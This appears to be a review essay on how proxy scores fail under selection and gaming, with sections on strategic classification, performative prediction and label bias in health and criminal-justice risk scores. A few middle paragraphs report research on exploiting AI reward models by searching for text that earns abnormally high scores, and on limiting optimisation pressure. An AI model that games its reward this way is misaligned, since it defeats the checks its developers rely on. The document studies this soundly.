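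Both sides accept the formula but disagree about how employers chose the staff in the old studies, which most of those studies never recorded. The criticism of the ranking is reasonable, and small differences between methods in the table above deserve little weight. But even if the 1998 figure of 0.51 is right, a cognitive test gives the employer only about half the gain of a perfect test.

### What several measures add

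Averaging several measures helps if their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel out. With k measures of equal quality, the variance of the discrepancy falls from b to b/k, and the correlation becomes

√(a / (a + b/k))

If one test has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the average of two such tests has a correlation of 0.63, the average of four has 0.76, and the average of nine has 0.87. The people who score in the top 10% on the average of four tests are on average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean on the target, compared with 0.88 for the top 10% on a single test. This is the same average as for the top 1% on a single test.

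Errors are rarely independent, however. Four written tests may all favour fast readers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of sources with related errors is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. If the correlation between any two errors is r, k sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0.5, four tests are worth 1.6 and raise the correlation with the target only to 0.59. An unlimited number would be worth just two. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* draws the practical conclusion that it often doesn't pay to consult many experts, because each extra one soon adds almost nothing. Averaging five models trained on the same supervisors' ratings has a similar limit, because all five share the supervisors' mistakes.

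Combining different kinds of measures is more promising. Sackett and colleagues estimate that a weighted combination of six common methods, including interviews, cognitive tests and questionnaires about past experience, has a correlation of 0.61 with job performance, against 0.42 for structured interviews alone. Without the cognitive test, the combination's correlation falls only to 0.56. Under the older estimates, it would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.46.

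Averaging several measures also gives some protection against rare large errors. Suppose the employer with 10,000 applicants averages four tests with independent errors, and the software fault affects only one of them. The 50 misread applicants then score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, instead of 4, and take fewer than 10 of the top 100 places instead of 46. If the same fault affects all four tests, averaging does not help.

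### The unknown shape of the errors

All these results depend on how the discrepancy is distributed, which cannot be derived mathematically. The assessor sees only the score M, and many different combinations of target and error produce the same spread of scores. Data from the 2,000 applicants also contain almost no information about an error that affects one person in 50,000.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of the scores that AI reward models give. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, then searched for text that would earn unusually high scores. Most results looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but doesn't prove it. Their theorems also require the errors to be independent of quality, which the researchers doubt. They add that a score with an upper limit can't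 have a heavy tail. Most scores of people have such a limit, but a limit of 100 doesn't help much if the 50 misread applicants all receive 100.

A high overall correlation also gives little assurance that the top-scoring option is a good one. In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and rated each by a proxy that underestimated how far users' tastes would shift towards what they had already seen. The correlation between the proxy and users' true satisfaction was 0.8. The version the proxy rated highest had a true value of 986, while the best available had 56,539.

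*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance at what point a proxy will start to fail, and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimise AI systems. It considers the strong Goodhart effect a plausible default. The theorems do not establish this, because they show what follows from each shape of error but not which shapes are common. Employers are in a better position than this argument implies, because they can stop at a moderate cutoff and examine the people above it. An independent check on even 20 of the top 100 scorers would probably have exposed the software fault, which had barely affected the correlation across all 10,000 applicants.

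## Theory: how people respond to a scoring rule they know

People who know how they will be scored can change their behavior to score better. Economists and computer scientists model people as weighing the value of a higher score against what it takes to get it. In these models, how much less informative faking makes the scores depends less on how easy it is to fake than on how much that ease varies from person to person.

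### Rewarding the tasks that are easy to measure

A reward can distort work even if nobody fakes anything. Firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff would respond strongly to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that they do so because most jobs involve several tasks, and the firm can measure only some of them.

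Suppose a support worker spends six hours a day answering customers and two hours helping new colleagues, and finds both equally tiring. On a fixed wage she has no reason to favour either, so she may divide the day as her manager asks. If the manager adds a small bonus for each customer, she earns the most by spending all eight hours on customers. If she finds the eighth hour of calls harder than the first, a small bonus shifts only some of her time to customers, and a larger one shifts more. A firm that needs both tasks done may therefore do better with no bonus. A quota for using a new software tool carries the same risk, because it counts how often staff use the tool rather than the work they get done.

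### A pass mark as a game in two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models faking as a game in which the assessor first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then sees the rule and may change their features, which takes money or effort. The assessor wants to accept those who deserved it on their original features. Someone the rule would reject changes their features only if acceptance is worth more to them than the least money or effort needed to secure it. In the paper's example, a school selects pupils by the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

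Suppose 2,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and those with 60 or more are qualified. Each is willing to put in up to 10 units of effort to pass, and faking one point takes 1 unit. If the pass mark is 60, an applicant with a true score of 50 will fake the ten points she needs, so everyone with a true score of 50 or more passes, including 200 people who aren't qualified.

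If the assessor raises the mark to 70, only applicants with true scores of 60 or more can reach it, so the right people pass. But the 200 qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 now have to fake too. They add 5 points each on average, or 1,000 in total, when they would have passed without faking under the lower mark.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this trade-off is general under fairly broad assumptions about costs. If an assessor improves on the accuracy of the rule that ignores faking, passing costs qualified people more. They argue that the best mark often lies between the two extremes. In the example, a mark of 65 lets in 100 unqualified applicants and costs the qualified ones 250 in total, which removes half the errors for a quarter of the cost.

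The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose each faked point takes members of one group 2 units of effort instead of 1. With the mark at 70, qualified members of that group with true scores between 60 and 65 would need more effort than passing is worth, so they fail. Milli and colleagues also looked at 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the threshold to guard against faking would widen the gap in what creditworthy people must do to qualify. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, how much effort each extra point takes, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

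Even a score that sorts people perfectly can use up much of what the sorting is worth to them. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, give a simple formula for the share of the benefit that people spend on proving themselves:

share wasted = r / (r + s)

Here r measures how steeply the reward rises as a person appears more able, and s measures how steeply the relative difficulty of getting a high score falls as actual ability rises. People waste half the benefit if r and s are equal, and a quarter if s is three times r. The formula is exact only when each 1% increase in ability changes the reward and the difficulty by fixed percentages, but waste rises with r and falls with s under broader conditions. Waste also rises with more competitors or fewer prizes, so 2,000 applicants for 50 jobs would waste more than 200 would.

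### Correcting for faking when everyone faces the same cost

Raising the pass mark by ten works because everyone can afford ten faked points. Hennessy and Goodhart derive a similar correction for a model that predicts a number. In their main case, an applicant who changes an input by an amount z pays cz²/2, where c sets how expensive changes are. If the model gives that input a weight w, she raises it until the last bit of faking costs as much as it adds to her prediction:

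change in the input = w / c

increase in the prediction = w² / c

Suppose a model has two inputs with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and c is 0.1. Each applicant raises the inputs by 6 and 8, which adds 3.6 and 6.4 points to the prediction, or 10 in all. Faking this much is as bad for her as losing 5 points. Since everyone does the same, the assessor can subtract 10 from every prediction and recover the accuracy the model had on honest data. Nobody then gains from faking, but an applicant who refuses to fake gets a prediction 10 points too low.

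If the cost of faking an input depends on the percentage change in it, the assessor has to reduce the weights instead of subtracting a constant. Hennessy and Goodhart also find that a statistician who cares only about accuracy uses larger weights than would be best for everyone, because the applicants bear the cost of faking. Spreading the weight over more inputs reduces that cost, because small changes to many inputs are cheaper than large changes to a few. For example, averaging two models halves the cost if they cause equally expensive faking but use entirely different inputs.

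### When some people can fake more cheaply

Neither correction works fully if faking is harder for some people than for others, because no single pass mark is right for everyone. Suppose each faked point takes 0.5 units of effort for some of the 2,000 applicants, who can fake up to 20 points, and 2 units for the rest, who can fake only five. With a pass mark of 70, applicants in the first group pass if their true score is at least 50, while those in the second need at least 65. Raising the mark to 80 keeps out every unqualified applicant in the first group but also excludes qualified applicants in the second whose true scores are below 75.

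*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes each person by two qualities. Her natural action is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and her gaming ability is how easily she can do more than that. An observer sees only one number, which mixes the two. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from that number about her gaming ability and less about her natural action.

Their companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), uses a version that is easy to calculate. People raise their scores in proportion to their gaming ability and to the weight w that the assessor gives the score:

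score = natural action + w × gaming ability

If the two qualities are independent, with variances v and g, the correlation between the score and the natural action is

√(v / (v + w²g))

Suppose both variances are 1. The score's correlation with what it is meant to measure is 0.89 when w is 0.5, 0.71 when w is 1 and 0.45 when w is 2. When w is 2, the score's correlation with gaming ability is 0.89, so it ranks people mainly by how easily they can fake. The formula is the same as the one for honest errors, except that the size of the errors now depends partly on how much the assessor relies on the score.

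Higher stakes sometimes improve a score. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an admission exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the admission exam, which fits the idea that wealthy families pay for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. This may be because some students don't try hard on a test that doesn't count, and because preparation teaches things that are useful later. In the theory, higher stakes can improve a score only if the ability to game it is related to what the assessor wants to know.

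### Retraining on people who have already adapted

An assessor who notices that a score has become less accurate will often retrain the model on recent data. But those data come from people who adapted to the old model, and the new model will change their behaviour again. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. The term covers any case in which a prediction changes the population it describes, including strategic classification.

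The formula above shows what can happen when an assessor repeatedly refits the weight to new data. Suppose again that both variances are 1. If people have adapted to a weight of w, the weight that best fits their data is 1/(1 + w²). An assessor who starts with a weight of 1 finds that people have faked a good deal and cuts the weight to 0.5. People then fake less, so the best weight for the next round of data is 0.8. Later rounds give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68. Perdomo and colleagues call a model with this final weight performatively stable, because it best fits the population it helped to produce.

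A stable model need not be the most accurate one. The stable weight of 0.68 gives an average squared error of 0.32, but a weight of 0.59 would give 0.29 because people would fake less. At the original weight of 1, the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* therefore recommends that the assessor commit to a lower weight than the data seem to justify. This commitment is hard to keep because people who have adapted to a weight of 0.59 produce data that support a weight of 0.74, so a statistician who didn't know the reason for the low weight would probably raise it.

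Retraining may also never settle. If the variance of gaming ability is nine times that of the natural action, the weight the assessor puts on the score ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13 from one round to the next.

Finding the best rule is harder when people can change many features at once. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases in which the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones, as with buying books. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network and found that it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the costs was partly wrong. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that no small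 change would improve. These results concern the worst case, and an assessor who only has to set one pass mark can ignore them.

### Faking and real improvement

An applicant may raise her score by becoming better at the job, but the pass-mark model treats every change as fake. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes such improvement from gaming by whether the change also causes the target to rise.

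Their example is a software company that gives applicants credit for contributing to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and extend. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers just contribute more, it produces extra contributions without extra skill. The company can't tell which is true from past applications, because skill and contributions correlate in both cases. It would need a randomised trial like the one with the certificate course.

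Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the target. Dropping every feature that isn't a cause doesn't solve the problem, because some of those features can still encourage improvement. The result of a typing test, for instance, doesn't make anyone a faster typist, but the easiest way to raise it is to practise typing. Whether a rule encourages improvement depends on which action people find easiest, and that depends on the effort each action takes as well as on the causes.

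Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can make useful effort the best choice. Suppose a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework from the internet. An hour of studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating is the best use of time. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. The student will study as long as the test makes up between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

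Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each, get the same marks and have 0.2 hours left over. No weighting will make her study, and neither will any more complicated rule under which higher marks never lower the overall score. The teacher would have to make cheating harder or find a piece of work that rewards only studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such rule can encourage a given mix of effort, a weighted sum can too. The model gives a strong argument for combining measures that one useful activity raises at the same time, even if each is easy to fake by itself.

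The result assumes that the teacher knows how effort turns into marks and that the student responds perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only partly understand the rule or what causes what. A student who doesn't realise that studying helps with both pieces of work may cheat even under the balanced grade. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the older assumption that a person's true label stays the same when her features change. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers what to do when gaming takes less effort than every route to improvement, and studies systems in which people move up and down levels over time.

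People may also change their behaviour in ways that are neither faking nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child welfare tool that counted families' use of public services as a risk factor. Eubanks argues that families could therefore avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of a high risk score.

### Keeping the rule secret

Hiding the rule is the simplest defence against gaming, but Hardt and colleagues object that information leaks, that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and that regulations sometimes require disclosure. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

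That last objection is the most serious, because secrecy can stop the assessor from correcting for faking. If everybody knows the rule and can fake equally easily, the assessor can subtract the effect. If only some people know it, their advantage looks like merit. A secret rule also can't encourage anyone to improve. Even so, Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may work well only if they stay secret. A rule that changes often may also give people too little time to learn it.

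### Giving less weight to what people can fake

An assessor can instead reduce the weight of features that are easy to fake. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a social network that ranks pages should give little weight to likes, even if likes predict quality well among honest pages. According to Hennessy and Goodhart, Ball shows how to underweight some features and overweight others so that the score is still right on average. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a manipulation-resistant model in a field experiment in Kenya.

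An assessor who discards a feature because people fake it also loses information. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, point out that this harms honest applicants whom the feature would have helped. For example, someone with a low income but large savings may fail to get a loan because the lender ignores savings, which other applicants lie about. Discarding a feature works best when the assessor has another measure of the same quality that is harder to fake.

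### Checking some of the answers

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti propose random audits as a way to keep such features. In their example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. If the lender catches her lying, she loses 2, which includes the loan and a penalty. She can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or overstate her assets, which costs 0.2. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, lying costs her 0.3 on average, so she lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 and she earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same at 20%, so any higher rate is enough to make her choose the credential. The same people may therefore game one institution's score and improve in response to another's, even if both use the same rule.

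Audits can also address the pass-mark problem. Suppose the mark stays at 60, and an applicant caught faking loses the pass and a further 20 as a penalty. Detecting 30% of fakers is then enough to deter even someone with a true score of 59, so the 800 qualified applicants have no need to fake. But audits also fail some honest applicants. If an honest applicant is a tenth as likely as a faker to fail, about 24 of the 800 lose 30 each, a total of 720. That is less than the 1,000 that qualified applicants lose when the mark is 70, but all of it falls on these few applicants, who did not fake.

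Once faking has stopped, extra audits only produce more false accusations. The assessor also has an incentive to check too little and punish too harshly, because heavier penalties allow fewer inspections. If it tripled the total loss to 90, it could detect only 10% of fakers and still deter people equally well, but about eight honest applicants would then lose 90 each. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an assessor who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the heaviest penalty allowed. If that harm grows faster than the penalty, society does better with more checks and milder penalties.

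Their main results assume that the assessor announces the audit rate. If the assessor keeps the rate secret and people underestimate it, they will fake more. Deterrence also fails if the checks miss one easy way to fake. A loan applicant who can inflate either her income or her assets will stop only when the lender checks both often enough. When there are many ways to fake and the number of inspections is fixed, choosing what to check becomes computationally intractable.

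## Records from deployed systems: when the predicted outcome is the wrong one

Checking applicants' answers doesn't fix a score that predicts the wrong outcome. A hospital that wants to measure illness but predicts spending will misjudge even patients who have never tried to influence their scores. To find the gap between the predicted outcome and the intended one, researchers need a measure that the model wasn't trained to predict.

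They usually take a score already in use, find a second measure that comes closer to the target than the label does, and compare people who have the same score. If H is the second measure, a score that treats two groups alike should satisfy

E[H | M = m, group A] = E[H | M = m, group B]

for every score m. If H is illness and group B has more of it at the same score, people in group B have to be sicker to get the same help.

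### A health score that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) applied this design to a score that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Healthcare Finance News identified Optum as the score's maker. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

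The researchers obtained the scores, the data behind them and the later medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure than white patients with the same scores. These measurements help support the finding because a count of diagnoses depends partly on what doctors choose to record.

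The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The error arose because the link between illness and spending differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They cost less for surgery and specialists but more for emergency visits and dialysis.

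All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments or fit them around work and childcare. Doctors' attitudes to Black patients and those patients' distrust of the health system may also contribute. The study doesn't measure how much each factor matters, but any of them would make spending understate Black patients' needs.

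To show the size of the gap, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result is not a forecast of what a better score would do, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, and never replaced anyone with a sicker white patient.

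### Changing the label

A more realistic test was to train new models on different labels and keep everything else the same. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" here means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
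| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Sick people tend to have high medical costs, so all three models find many patients who are both sick and expensive to treat. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but a hospital that looked only at overall performance could easily have treated the labels as interchangeable. The model that predicted illness captured less of the spending, which would count against it if the programme's purpose were to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs overall, which is a good reason to prefer a label other than total spending.

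Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the label on existing data, so the 84% does not describe what happened to patients. The researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

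Later work supports using chronic illness rather than cost as the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a different statistic, based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. High-risk Black and white patients differed clearly when the label was cost, but not significantly when it was chronic illness. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained with every label. The health data guidelines in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* now recommend that the makers of datasets explain who chose each label and how, and flag proxies, such as cost used to represent need. This would help a hospital notice the problem, but someone would still have to collect a better label.

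### Arrests in place of offences

A better label is harder to find in criminal justice. Courts and prisons use risk scores to help decide whom to detain or release. Many of these scores predict whether police will arrest a person again, but they are meant to predict whether the person will commit another crime, and crimes often go unrecorded.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score used in Florida, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Supporters of the score replied that defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates whatever their race. Both sides measured the score against arrests. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, observe that most tests for racial bias effectively treat arrests as an unbiased record of crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal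 Justice* (2026) concludes that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending.

How arrests misrepresent offending depends on the offence. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

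| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the racial gap reflects where the incidents took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and in each area the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders. If 100 people in each city each commit one recorded simple assault, police would arrest about 26 in Memphis and 54 in Nashville. A model that predicts arrests well would therefore rate the Nashville group as about twice as risky for the same behaviour.

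Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low arrest rates in areas with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data can't show whether either explanation is right, and they exclude unreported crimes. The researchers also couldn't isolate an effect of race, because the size and sometimes the direction of their estimates depended on which crimes they sampled.

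The bias is probably reversed for drug offences. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) finds that differences in how often people use marijuana don't explain the racial gap in arrests. The gap shrinks when the comparison uses days on which people bought the drug in public, which Black people reported doing more often. Police therefore seem to concentrate on visible offences. A score based on arrest data could then overstate a Black defendant's relative risk of a drug offence and understate the relative risk of an assault.

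Some researchers look for outcomes that depend less on the police. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, expresses more confidence in studies of whether defendants appear in court. Courts record appearances well, but missing a hearing is different from committing a crime. Catalonia's prisons have used a score called RisCanvi since 2009, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that even a return to prison there does not always mean a new offence. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) instead estimate how many offences the arrest records miss. Such estimates can show how far off a score might be, but they need information that police records don't contain.

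### When more information makes a score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model all the available data can be a mistake when the label differs systematically from the target. Developers often include everything, reasoning that the model need not use data that doesn't help.

Suppose two men each have three past arrests. Carl lives where police catch half of all offences, so he has probably committed about six. Dan lives where they catch a quarter, so he has probably committed about 12. If the average in both places is four offences, and each man's behaviour moves halfway back to that average, Carl will commit five offences next year and Dan eight. Police will arrest Carl 2.5 times on average and Dan twice. A model that uses their neighbourhoods correctly predicts more arrests for Carl and ranks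 him as the greater risk, although Dan will commit more offences. Leaving out the neighbourhoods would make the ranking less wrong, because the two men would then get equal scores.

The general result shows when to leave a feature out. Let c be the feature's weight in predicting the label, and d its weight in predicting the target on the same scale, with the other features held constant. In a simple linear model, adding the feature changes the average squared error against the target by

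(c² − 2cd) × v

where v is the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. If c is positive, the feature makes the score worse whenever d is less than half of c. In the researchers' own model of arrests, where neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and the other links have a strength of 0.4, c is 0.37 and d is −0.08. Including neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest and damages predictions of crime.

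An assessor can calculate c from the data but usually has to guess d. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the records of 25,918 people arrested in one American county, and simulated their later offending because nobody had measured it. Leaving the neighbourhood out of the score made it more accurate under some assumptions and less accurate under others. When the label and the target differ only by random noise, adding information generally improves the score.

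The health data allow a firmer test because they include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the original records. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details such as age and sex. Whatever the programme's size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year. It also selected more Black patients. A hospital that can't change what its model predicts may therefore improve its score by dropping inputs that have little direct connection with illness.

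### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Selective labels cause errors even when the label records the right outcome. Suppose a bank receives 400 applications from people with no credit history. Its loan officers interview them all and approve the 100 who seem most dependable, of whom 90 repay. If half of the other 300 would have repaid, the true repayment rate for the whole group is 60%, but the rate in the bank's records is 90%. If the bank relied on those records, dropped the interviews and approved all 400 applicants, it would expect 40 defaults and get 160.

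Comparing strict and lenient officers can recover part of the missing information. Suppose the bank assigns applications to officers at random. A strict officer approves 100 of her 400 applicants, and 10 default. A lenient colleague approves 200 of 400, and 40 default. The two pools should be alike, so the extra 100 approvals account for the extra 30 defaults. The applicants the strict officer only just rejects would therefore default about 30% of the time, three times the rate among those she approves.

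The bank can also use the lenient officer's loans to test a model fairly. It knows how all 200 turned out, so it can remove the 100 that the model rates worst and count the defaults among the other 100. If there are fewer than 10, that would suggest the model chooses better than the strict officer when both approve a quarter of applicants. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method that uses differences in acceptance rates this way.

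The comparison needs random or nearly random assignment. The 30% figure also assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one does, which may be false if they look for different qualities. Neither officer approves the least promising 200 applicants in a pool, so the bank learns nothing about them unless it lends to some of them.

### How a label departs from its target

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts these problems in one framework with five sources of error. Measurement error, such as when costs are used to measure illness, can affect any prediction. The other four (intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding) arise only when the decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone observes it.

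The effects of an intervention are easy to miss because they make a successful programme look unnecessary. Suppose a college tutors 100 struggling students and 20 fail, but 60 would have failed without tutoring. A model trained on these records will give similar students a 20% risk of failure, which is their risk with tutoring. A college that reserves tutoring for students at high risk may then stop helping them. To decide whom to tutor, the college needs to predict what would happen without tutoring.

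Selection bias means that past decisions left some kinds of people underrepresented in the data, as with the bank's applicants who had no credit history. Confounding means that something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. The officers' impressions from interviews, for example, influenced who got loans and were related to who repaid, so adjusting for everything on the application form won't make the approved applicants comparable with the rejected ones.

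Guerdan and colleagues separate measuring the target from predicting the measurement. They draw on Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who apply the social sciences' theory of measurement to computer systems. A firm that trains a model on supervisors' ratings would therefore need separate evidence that the ratings are valid and reliable. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about fairness, which statistical formulas also measure imperfectly.

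Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of algorithms. Of these, 66 relied on three assumptions: that the label was the same as the target, that the person and the algorithm had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. The results of those 66 experiments may not carry over to a court or a welfare office, where all three assumptions are usually false.

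### Checking a label when the target is out of reach

A thought experiment called the oracle test can expose a bad label before anyone builds a model. The assessor imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly, then considers what would still worry them. For example, a perfect forecast of health costs would still give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

Assessors can also check a score against several outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats agreement across outcomes such as rearrest and failure to appear as evidence that a risk score is valid. This evidence is weaker if the outcomes share a source of error, as arrests and convictions do. Overall agreement can also hide a difference between groups. The cost model and the illness model each predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, and only the comparison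 by race showed how much the choice of label mattered.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for whether a score predicts something it shouldn't. The assessor picks one or more acceptable outcomes, such as university grades, and an unacceptable one, such as race. After adjusting the score to suit each outcome, the assessor compares the average prediction errors. The score passes if

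error for the unacceptable outcome > error for every acceptable outcome

by more than chance would explain. In an admissions example, the score passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, since the test may have too little data to detect a real difference. Passing has limits too, because a score can predict grades better than race and still be a poor guide to who will do well.

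Employers who buy hiring scores often have little evidence that the scores work. A 2020 survey by Manish Raghavan and colleagues found that only one of 18 vendors of automated hiring assessments had published a validation study. Others may have had unpublished studies, and the count is too old to describe the products on sale in 2026. Even a published study may test the wrong outcome. Coston points out that evaluations of hiring models often use past hiring decisions as the outcome, which tests whether a model agrees with earlier recruiters, not whether it finds good staff.

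### The limits of these studies

The second measure in an equal-score comparison is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so counting diagnoses could understate the needs of the same people whose needs spending understates. If so, the true gap in the health study would be larger than the reported one. The number of illnesses also doesn't show who would gain most from extra nursing, which a hospital with few places needs to know. Some critics object to using predictions at all to decide how people are treated, and predicting a different outcome would not answer that objection.

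These studies also can't show how often deployed scores predict the wrong outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, a combination that companies rarely let outsiders see. Systems can't be studied this way if their owners refuse access, and the owners who agree may differ from those who don't. Outsiders can still submit made-up résumés to a closed hiring system and compare the scores, but they won't learn how the people it selects perform at work.

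## Records of past decisions: scoring people by how well they decide

Some employers want to score people on their judgement. A hospital may want to know which doctors diagnose most accurately, and a tax authority may want to know which auditors are best at spotting fraud. Both have years of recorded decisions, but the records usually show only what each expert decided, not what the right decision was.

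Outcomes are an unreliable guide to how well someone decides. Suppose a research funder can spend $100,000 on one of two projects. The first has a 90% chance of returning $150,000, an expected gain of $35,000. The second has a 10% chance of returning $2 million, an expected gain of $100,000. A funder that can afford to lose the money should choose the second, but that choice will look like a mistake nine times in ten. A manager scored on the share of projects that succeed will learn to pick the first.

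Often nobody learns the right answer. A panel of specialists could review a doctor's diagnoses, but reviewing more than a few would cost too much. Doctors are also hard to compare because each patient usually sees only one.

### Estimating accuracy from a few known answers

*Who Is a Better Decision Maker?* (Geva and Saar-Tsechansky, 2021) ranks experts using only their past decisions, with no record of which were correct. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) builds on that ranking to estimate how often each expert is right.

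Suppose 20 doctors have each decided whether several hundred patients have a certain disease, and a panel has established the right answer for five of each doctor's patients. The method first trains a separate model on each doctor's records to predict what that doctor would decide, given a patient's symptoms and test results. Where the panel has an answer, it replaces the doctor's.

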